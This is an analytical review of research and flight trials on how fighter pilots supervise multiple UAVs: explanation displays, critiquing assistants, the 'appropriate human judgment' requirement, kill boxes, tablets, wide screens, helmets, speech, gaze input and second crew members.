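Putting the explanation on another page keeps the main view clear, but the pilot has to decide to open it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose between a basic display and a full explanation. The full explanation took no extra time to load and did not clutter the screen, and participants earned a bonus for choosing the right vehicle. They still opened it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Of the 161 participants, 33 never opened it.

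In the first experiment, participants opened the explanation more often for missions they found difficult. They opened it only slightly more often when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, on 40% of high-risk missions compared with 37% of low-risk ones. If pilots behave the same way, they are unlikely to check a plan that looks simple, even if it involves a weapon.

Having the choice did not make participants more accurate than always seeing either display. The full explanation didn't reliably improve overall accuracy either, so these two experiments can't show how many mistakes people missed by leaving it closed. They do show that designers shouldn't assume people will open an explanation just because it is available. For an attack, the software should probably display its reasons automatically.

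### Several explanations at once

Participants in the planning experiments dealt with one recommendation at a time, but a pilot supervising several UAVs may get several at once. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions in which small drones changed their behaviour and the screen showed the reason. One drone might fly lower and slower because of mist, while another switched from searching to tracking a person. When events happened at the same time, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them, although they were taking a course on drone software.

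The researchers then changed the display to show a drone's full explanation only when its confidence in a decision was low. Otherwise, a coloured border indicated that the drone was acting on its own. The pilot has less to read with this design, but gets the least explanation when a drone is confident and wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and started tracking it. If the drone had been confident, the pilot would have seen only a coloured border and the video.

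Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend prioritising explanations of behaviour that could jeopardise the mission. That seems a better rule for armed UAVs, because a mistake about a target is at least as dangerous when made with high confidence as with low confidence.

The lack of added workload in Mercado's experiment therefore may not apply to a screen full of explanations. Even a single explanation can take effort. Chan describes an experiment by Helldin on classifying targets, in which adding the software's reasoning improved performance but increased decision time and workload.

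### An assistant that criticises the pilot's orders

All these displays present the software's answer before the person has worked one out. The assistant that Dudek developed in Munich instead waits for the pilot to give a UAV a command, then checks it. If the command's settings could harm the mission, the assistant flags them and suggests an alternative. By then, the pilot has thought about the problem and should be harder to mislead.

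The study by Gegoff and colleagues offers a little support for this idea. Participants judged the accuracy of the software's information correctly 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Recommendations also raised the share of correct vehicle choices from 85% to 89%, so withholding them would have done more harm than good.

Dudek compared the critiquing assistant with one that proposed the settings from the start. German Air Force fighter pilots configured attacks on clusters of targets while new targets kept appearing on the map. A graphic on the map showed the expected damage from the chosen settings. Each assistant worked properly in some conditions and made mistakes in others.

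Criticism did not show the expected advantage over proposals. With a faulty assistant, pilots sent slightly more wrongly configured orders when it criticised than when it proposed. With working assistants, they made one more error with proposals than with criticism, across 136 trials of each. Proposals were also faster to use, caused less workload and got better usability ratings.

Pilots rated the critiquing assistant's mistakes as more obvious and trusted it less, although the two assistants were about equally reliable. According to the dissertation's abstract, critiquing can improve the detection of system errors, but that claim is based on the pilots' ratings, and the orders they sent don't support it.

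Dudek offers three explanations for the result. Critiquing took longer, so pilots probably had less time to notice mistakes. The damage graphic probably helped more with proposals, because pilots could see at once what a proposed setting would do. Some pilots misused the critiquing assistant by sending a wrong order to get its solution, which they sometimes accepted without checking. At least one faulty order got through this way.

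Some of the wrong orders came after a pilot had chosen a zoom level at which the damage graphic was not fully visible. This is direct evidence from fighter pilots that mistakes can go unnoticed when the useful part of the picture is off the screen, though it doesn't prove that the zoom caused the errors.

Dudek suggests using proposals for frequent, minor decisions, such as the settings of an order, and criticism for rare, important ones, such as which targets come first. This division is sensible if pilots have time to think about the important decisions, though the experiment did not test it. Dudek also recommends showing the pilot's solution and the assistant's side by side so the pilot can compare them quickly, but this would need more screen space.

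### Whether approving a summary counts as judgement

Under US policy, what the pilot must see is a legal and ethical question as well as a practical one. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026). That requirement does not specify how much judgement is appropriate or what the operator has to see. A working veto would satisfy a lenient reading, but a stricter one would also require the display to give the pilot enough information to judge when to use it.

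The case for the stricter reading runs as follows:

1. To exercise judgement over an attack, a person has to understand the case at hand.
2. Understanding it requires certain information, such as what the target is, how the software identified it and who is nearby.
3. A compact summary may leave that information out.
4. A pilot who approves an attack from such a summary is therefore not exercising judgement, even with the power to refuse.

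People who worry that humans will approve actions they don't understand often call for "meaningful human control", by which they mean that a person should be able to make informed decisions that affect the use of force.

Trained commanders also act on summaries. A commander may approve a strike after a short briefing without looking at the raw radar data, and few people would say the commander exercised no judgement. Training and experience teach a commander what briefings tend to omit and what to ask about.

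A pilot can exercise judgement without seeing everything, as military commanders do when they decide from summaries. But a commander can ask an unexpected question, and another officer may object. The pilot may have only seconds, and the software may not be able to answer a question its designers did not anticipate. Planning software that also grades its own plans is like an officer who proposes a strike and writes the only assessment of it. Commanders also make mistakes when they rely on summaries, so their example is better evidence that the practice is accepted than that it is safe.

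A more useful test is to ask which mistakes would leave the summary unchanged. A summary like the one on the German display could miss all of these:

| Mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The planner missed a missile site | The sites used in the plan, next to those on the fighter's own map |
| The software mistook a bus for a launcher | A camera picture of the target |
| The target has moved | A warning that the sighting is old |
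| The commander has changed the objective | The objective that the software is working towards |

The pilot needs all this before approving an attack, but not for every UAV all the time. Four lines of 30 characters, at the 5 mm text size used earlier, would take 120 by 30 mm, or about 9% of the F-22's centre screen. A camera picture the size of the small videos in Carretta and colleagues' experiments would add 13%. The total is about 22%, slightly less than the quarter of the screen set aside earlier for status blocks.

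The information for one decision at a time would therefore fit on the display, at least if the small picture is good enough to identify the target. By the earlier estimate of three or four fixations a second, reading the text would take about five seconds, and studying the picture would take longer. If three UAVs send requests for permission to attack at the same time, the pilot can view the cases one after another on the same part of the screen, but the third has to wait, so time limits the pilot sooner than display area does.

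### A simulator for shared control

Paul and colleagues built a simulator for studying how to divide control between a pilot and AI. Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter, attack ground targets, refuel in the air, avoid missile sites and use information from a drone. In a preliminary study, they flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that suggested it take control of altitude and heading. They could accept or reject each suggestion.

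| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed strikes | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Alertness was higher, even though one would expect it to fall as automation takes over more of the flying. Having to answer the AI's recommendations may have kept participants engaged. But the study was very small. The averages fit eight flights per condition, which would mean only four participants flying each condition twice. The AI condition is also listed last in each round. If everyone flew in that order, practice would explain part of the improvement.

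The simulator's designers want the human to keep active and informed control, but they also say the AI may act without waiting for the pilot when time is critical. That could save an aircraft from a missile. If the same rule covered weapons, the pilot would lose the chance to object in the situations where checking is hardest.

The published results don't include how often participants rejected a bad recommendation. The Munich researchers' advice to include deliberate failures applies here too. Adding a few unsafe recommendations, such as a heading into a no-fly zone, would show whether participants are still in control or only approving what the automation recommends.

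## Tablets, wide screens, helmets and speech

The calculations so far assume a fixed cockpit, but an air force can add a screen, replace the screens with a larger one, or use sound, speech and vibration for some of the communication between the pilot and the UAVs. If these changes work, the shortage of display area is a temporary engineering problem rather than a limit on supervision.

Some of these options ease the limit on display area, and others ease the limit on the pilot's time. In the earlier formulas, there is enough display area for *A*/*a* UAVs and enough pilot time for *T*/*t*. A tablet increases *A*. Speech recognition doesn't increase *A*, but it can reduce *t* if it makes orders quicker to give. Only a second person adds much to *T*.

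| Option | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Display area and touch input | Looking down, and a second map to compare with the first |
| Single wide touchscreen | Display area and touch input | New cockpit hardware and software |
| Helmet symbols | Information without looking down | Symbols in front of the outside view |
| Speech | Input without using hands or eyes | Competes with the radio |
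| Gaze with buttons | Input with both hands on the controls | Wrong selections on a crowded map |
| Vibration | Alerts without looking or listening | Very few distinct messages |
| Second crew member | Another person's attention | A second seat |

### Why tablets came first

A fighter's screens depend on its operational flight program, the software that also runs its avionics and connects its weapons. Changing that software is slow. TWZ reported in 2022 that Raytheon engineers found it faster and easier to give the pilot a tablet, especially during testing.

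The latest version of the Super Hornet already had a wide touchscreen, but when Boeing and the US Navy used the jet to command three UAVs in 2022, the crew entered the orders on a separate tablet. According to AIN's *Super Hornet Demonstrates Multi-Vehicle Manned-unmanned Teaming Operations*, Boeing had to write software so that the jet's computer could pass on the commands. The team went from software development to completed flight tests in under six months. Boeing expected the tablet's functions to move to the wide screen eventually.

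Quick installation is a good reason to start with a tablet, but it doesn't show that pilots can work with one in combat. Steve Fino, a former F-15C pilot on the Raytheon team, conceded that the tablet was less than ideal because pilots don't want something else to look at. Michael Atwood, a vice-president of General Atomics, had flown in a jet with a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft (TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*). Atwood's account is one person's recollection, but his company sells UAVs and had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

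Looking away for a few seconds can leave a pilot out of position. In *The rapid evolution of Typhoon* (Baulkwill, 2026), a BAE Systems press briefing, the former Royal Air Force pilot Andrew Mallery-Blythe described intercepting a target less than five miles away. If the pilot's attention is in the wrong place for a few seconds, he said, the fighter can end up ten miles behind the target instead of two or three. He was talking about a targeting pod, but the same would apply to a tablet on the thigh. In the Navy's formation-flying study, pilots with a tablet on the canopy rail drifted away from the lead aircraft.

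The other drawback is that a tablet may not show the whole situation. The fighter's main display combines information from its radar, other sensors and data links. A tablet shows only what the aircraft's computers send to it. Suppose it receives the UAVs' positions but not the position of a missile site that the fighter has just detected. The pilot has to find the site on the main map, work out where it would be on the tablet, and check whether a UAV's route passes too close. If the two maps differ in scale or orientation, this takes longer and makes mistakes more likely.

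Engineers can solve this by sending the full picture to the tablet, but that requires more changes to the aircraft's software, which the tablet was meant to avoid.

### What the trials have tested

Fighter crews have now commanded UAVs in several public trials:

| Date | Fighter | UAVs | Pilot's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Super Hornet | 3 | Tablet |
| 2025 | F-16C and F-15E | 2 or 4 XQ-58A | Unclear |
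| October 2025 | F-22 | 1 MQ-20 | Tablet |
| Reported January 2026 | F-35s in a simulator | Several simulated CCA | Tablet |
| Reported February 2026 | F-22 | 1 MQ-20 | Probably a tablet |
| Reported May 2026 | F-35 on the ground | 1 MQ-20 | Tablet |
| October 2026 | F-22 | 1 FQ-44 | Unclear |

An F-22 pilot first controlled a drone wingman in flight on 21 October 2025, over a test range in Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered aircraft that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The F-22 carried an added computing module and a new radio to connect it to the pilot's tablet and the drone.

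Military Times (2026) reported in February that an F-22 and an MQ-20 had worked together again at Edwards Air Force Base in California. BoltFlight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* lists the orders, which included flying to waypoints, patrolling and engaging an airborne threat. Software aboard the MQ-20 turned these orders into manoeuvres. The pilot probably used Bashi, Autonodyne's tablet-based interface. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Bashi has worked with the F-22 and the F-35, and that Lockheed Martin had used its own interface for the October flight.

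In the F-35 trial, which General Atomics (2026) announced on 27 May, the pilot sent orders to the airborne MQ-20 through a satellite link. The F-35 was on the ground at the time, according to The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026). The pilot could order manoeuvres, change waypoints and have the drone relay the positions that other aircraft were broadcasting.

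The number of UAVs in the 2025 exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida is uncertain. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, writes that the F-16C and F-15E pilots each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, which would make four, but Fletcher (2026), in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*, counts two in total. Fletcher mainly describes a Navy simulator exercise in Maryland, where F-35 pilots used tablets to control several CCA at once and fought alongside them.

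In the October 2026 flight, the Fury's software turned the F-22 pilot's orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. D'Urso notes that fighters had flown beside both CCA types that summer without controlling them.

These trials are good evidence that a fighter can send an order and that a UAV will carry it out. In the Super Hornet trial, the UAVs executed every command as intended. But the trials tested the radios, the software and the UAVs, not how well the pilot flew in the meantime or whether the pilot would have noticed a fault. In the F-35 trial, the pilot was on the ground with no aircraft to fly, so the trial couldn't measure how commanding a UAV affects a pilot's flying.

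Of these accounts, only the Eglin one includes a claim about the effect on the pilot. Hodges writes that the flight reduced pilot workload and improved situation awareness, but gives no measurements and no comparison. Without a comparison, the claim is hard to interpret. Supervising two UAVs is presumably more work than supervising none, so workload can only have fallen relative to another way of doing the same mission.

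The published accounts of the other trials contain no measurements of workload or awareness either. The Air Force may well have such measurements, since Hodges writes that data from the flight will inform later development. Publishing even a simple comparison would help, such as how accurately the same pilots flew the same mission with and without the UAVs.

Four of the seven trials also involved only one UAV. A pilot with one UAV has no queue of aircraft waiting for help and rarely needs to switch pages. Even with good measurements, those four trials could not have shown whether display area, attention or automation would limit a pilot first when supervising four or eight UAVs.

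### One wide screen for the Typhoon

The British company BAE Systems is developing a more ambitious display for the Eurofighter Typhoon. Its *Medulla* describes a single 12-by-22-inch screen that would replace three 6-by-6-inch screens, with about 2.4 times their combined area and 1.65 times the area of the F-35's screen. With the earlier layout, a quarter of it would hold 22 status blocks, plenty for eight UAVs.

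In a concept that BAE Systems showed in July 2026, two Typhoons work with four CCA off the east coast of Scotland. The middle of the screen shows the tactical picture, and another part lists each CCA's heading, height, speed, sensors and weapons. Mallery-Blythe said the aim was to let the pilot think about the fight instead of zooming in and out, pressing buttons and checking fuel. The design tries to spare the pilot the work of looking up information by keeping everything in view.

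The pilot also draws a red rectangle, called a kill box, on the map and activates it with a button on the screen. The CCA may then attack anything that enters the box. The Typhoons stay about 114 miles from the enemy while the CCA fire the missiles from less than half that distance. For other tasks, BAE Systems is looking at letting pilots give simple commands with the buttons already on the stick and throttle (known as HOTAS, or hands on throttle and stick). The pilot doesn't have to control each CCA closely, which Mallery-Blythe said would be far too much work.

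If the concept reduces workload, the larger screen may not be the main reason. One kill box replaces a separate attack order for every target, and a pilot could draw the same rectangle on the F-22's 8-inch screen. BAE Systems has changed both the screen size and how much the pilot delegates. To separate their effects, researchers would have to test the kill box on the old screens and individual orders on the new one.

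A kill box also moves the pilot's decision to a time before the targets arrive. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the pilot has to notice and cancel the authorisation before a CCA fires. At 480 knots, the friendly aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so a pilot who spots the mistake when the aircraft is 8 miles from the box has a minute to stop the attack. A large map could be very useful because the pilot can see the box and the surrounding traffic without zooming.

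The evidence for the display is still thin. *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE* (Jennings, 2026) describes a simulator demonstration given to journalists that June by Mallery-Blythe, who knows the concept far better than an ordinary squadron pilot would. In a press release quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Eurofighter Typhoons to Receive Touchscreen Cockpit Display Upgrades*, the company promised that the screen would "significantly reduce cognitive workload" but gave no figures. In Marsh's experiment, people took longer to search the larger of two displays, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

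### Helmets and headsets

A helmet display can show information wherever the pilot looks. At the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026, BAE Systems presented Project Intuity, a prototype that projects information from several sources onto the visor (*As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026)). Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Reveals Helmet-Mounted Sight Tech Demo* calls it a demonstrator. Published trials of helmet symbols for supervising UAVs seem to be lacking, so the case for using such symbols rests mostly on reasoning.

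A visor is well suited to urgent information, such as an arrow towards a UAV in trouble, because the pilot can see it without looking down. With such an arrow, the supervisor in the earlier example might not have missed UAV 4's lost data link. A visor is much less suited to replacing the map, because it shows direction but the pilot has to read distance from a number or look at a map. If one UAV is 20 nautical miles ahead and another is 60 miles away in the same direction, their symbols overlap on the visor but are 5 cm apart on an F-22 map covering 160 miles. Every symbol also covers part of the outside view, which a fighter pilot may be searching for another aircraft.

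A mixed-reality headset provides a rough test of what happens when display area is no longer scarce. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the buildings their simulated drones were inspecting. A flat map and a status board floated beside it, and the pilots could move and resize these views. The number of drones rose to 15.

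The pilots kept good situation awareness with five to ten drones. Beyond that, their workload rose and they mostly waited for the system to report a problem. The sample was very small, at six people, and a headset shows only part of the surrounding space at a time, so some information was still out of view. But the result suggests that attention limits how many drones a pilot can supervise, even when the display can extend in every direction. A fighter pilot would probably reach that limit with fewer aircraft, because inspection drones work in a stable environment and don't come under fire.

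Early versions of FleetScape automatically zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected. This was quick, but it made pilots lose track of the rest of the mission, so the team replaced it with a gentler movement. Even with almost unlimited room, the pilots wanted a fixed overview and a compact list of alerts in addition to the model.

### Touch, speech and gaze

A pilot can take longer to give an order than to read the information it is based on. For the Munich fighter simulator, Dudek built four ways to assign tasks to UAVs: pressing buttons on a touchscreen timeline, making gestures on the touchscreen, speaking, and looking at an object while pressing buttons on the stick and throttle.

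No single experiment compared tablets, wide screens, helmets and speech. In a preliminary study, ten officers and officer cadets assigned tasks to three UAVs using touch buttons or speech. Participants preferred the buttons and got better results with them when planning on the ground before the mission, when they had time to lay out the whole plan on the timeline and see how its parts fitted together. In every phase of flight, speech gave better results and was more popular.

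The main experiment left out the touch buttons and compared the other three methods. Eight German Air Force fighter pilots each commanded three UAVs and had to destroy enemy vehicles before they crossed a river. New vehicles appeared at ever shorter intervals. The pilots were supposed to attack tanks and amphibious carriers but leave Humvees alone, and each UAV had limited weapons. Dudek had each pilot fly three missions with each method and three in which the pilot was free to choose among them.

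| Result | Touch gestures | Speech | Gaze with buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to assign a task | 8.9 s | 9.1 s | 10.4 s |
| Median for each pilot's fastest tenth | 4.3 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |
| Targets destroyed | 85.5% | 84.8% | 81.7% |
| Humvees attacked, excluding the first mission | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Median workload score | 50.8 | 53.8 | 56.3 |
| Share of orders when pilots could choose | 2.4% | 75.9% | 21.7% |

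Touch gestures and speech were almost equally fast overall, and both were faster than gaze, although gaze was the fastest under ideal conditions. Dudek ranks speech first overall, which is reasonable if attacks on the wrong vehicles count heavily. None of the ten such errors occurred with speech, perhaps because having to name a target forces the pilot to check what it is. If the three methods were equally prone to this mistake, the chance that one of them would escape all ten errors is only about 5%. But several of the errors could have come from the same pilot, so the advantage needs confirming.

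The pilots' preferences didn't match the measurements very well. They rated speech as the fastest and most reliable method, although touch gestures were slightly faster and had lower workload scores. When they could choose, they hardly ever used touch gestures. Seven of the eight used speech for most or all of their orders, and the eighth mostly used gaze. The officers and cadets in another preliminary study also assigned tasks fastest with touch gestures but chose speech most often.

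Map clutter probably explains much of this. All eight pilots said clutter interfered with touch gestures and gaze, but only three said it interfered with speech. In the recordings, pilots switched from gaze to speech when symbols were too close together to select. Clutter seemed to bother them more when they had to select a symbol than when they only had to read the map.

The display area a pilot needs depends partly on the input method. For some pilots, the eye tracker was wrong by more than 2 cm, especially when they looked towards the bottom of the screen and their eyelids partly covered their eyes. On an F-22 map covering 160 nautical miles, 2 cm corresponds to about 16 nautical miles. If the Typhoon's new screen showed the same 160 nautical miles from top to bottom, 2 cm would still be more than 10. A larger map helps a little, but a better eye tracker, or a second step to choose between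 nearby symbols, would help more. Selecting symbols by speech requires no space between them, as long as the pilot can read their names.

Faster input could let one pilot supervise substantially more aircraft. In the earlier example, a pilot with half their time free could supervise 2.5 UAVs that each needed 15 seconds of attention at a time. If giving the order takes 9 of those seconds, cutting it to 4, close to the fastest gaze times, would raise the limit to 3.5 without any additional display area. Removing the 10-second search for the right page raised the limit from 1.7 to 2.5. Faster input and better access to information are therefore about equally valuable here, and a designer can pursue both.

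Speech also interfered with answering radio calls, which the average times don't show. In missions where pilots had to answer calls addressed to them, their median response time was 2.57 seconds when they used speech for the UAVs and 2.34 seconds when they used touch gestures, and they answered fewer calls correctly with speech. In other missions they had to watch for a red triangle on the map, and they responded correctly more often with speech than with the other two methods. Each method interfered most with tasks that needed the same hands, eyes or voice.

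Speech's share of orders rose from 64% with no extra task to 81% with the radio task, although one might expect pilots to switch away from speech when the radio was busy. Providing several methods therefore doesn't ensure that pilots use the best one at each moment. Dudek still recommends two very different methods, so that the pilot has a backup when one works poorly. This seems sensible, even though having a choice did not clearly improve the results.

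The simulator also left out much of what makes input difficult in a fighter. The pilots' own aircraft flew a holding pattern by itself, so they could take their hands off the controls without consequence. In combat, having to do so would be a disadvantage of touch gestures. Fino argued that speech recognition is easier to build for pilots than for a home voice assistant because pilots' vocabulary is fixed in a tactics manual, but acknowledged that an excited pilot in a dogfight may not use the right words. Speech recognition could therefore fail when the pilot's hands and eyes are busiest.

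### Alerts by sound and vibration

The UAVs can also report by sound, which needs no display area. Six fighter pilots who tested the Munich system rated its audible messages much better than its visual ones. They considered the audible information more important, and its wording was closer to the standard phrases they already knew.

However, sound is a slow way to get an overview. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a ten-word report on one UAV takes four seconds, and reports on eight take 32 seconds. By the earlier estimate, a pilot can read seven status blocks in about four seconds. Spoken reports also interrupt other radio traffic, so they work best for changes the pilot needs to know about.

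In another of Dudek's preliminary studies, ten officers and cadets answered questions from the UAVs either by listening and speaking or by reading and pressing buttons. They were slower with the spoken questions but made fewer mistakes. Dudek suggests using speech for important questions and the screen for urgent ones. Putting urgent questions on the screen would work less well for a pilot who is looking outside, because the pilot won't see them until looking down.

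Vibration could attract the pilot's attention without adding to the radio traffic. The vest in Wang and colleagues' experiment indicated only where a hazard was, but a vest with eight positions and two patterns could convey 16 messages, enough to identify one of four UAVs and one of four problems. The pilot would have to memorise the code and feel the signals through flight gear while the aircraft was shaking. There seem to be no published tests of such signals for supervising UAVs from a fighter, so vibration is promising mainly as a prompt to look at the display.

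### A second crew member

Adding a person is the most direct way to relieve a shortage of attention. With the same UAVs as in the earlier example, a back-seater who can spare 80% of their time can supervise four while the pilot concentrates on flying and fighting. If the pilot helped, the two could in principle supervise 6.5, but the practical number would be lower because each would have to keep track of the other's orders.

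The main drawback of using a second crew member to control the drones is that the aircraft needs a second seat, which would require a major redesign of the F-22 or F-35. Newdick (2026), in *Typhoons Paired With CCA Fighter Drones Armed With Meteor Missiles*, reports that some countries' concepts rely heavily on two-seat fighters, with the back-seater controlling the drones. Britain has instead scrapped its oldest two-seat Typhoons, which makes it more important there to keep a single pilot's workload low.

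The best evidence for adding a second crew member comes from the Army's helicopter simulator, where a co-pilot/gunner managed at least three UAVs. A second seat usually has its own screens, so this result doesn't show whether display area or attention was the limit. Researchers could test this by comparing one pilot who has the screen area of both seats with two people who share the area of one. If the pair supervised more UAVs, attention would be the tighter limit.
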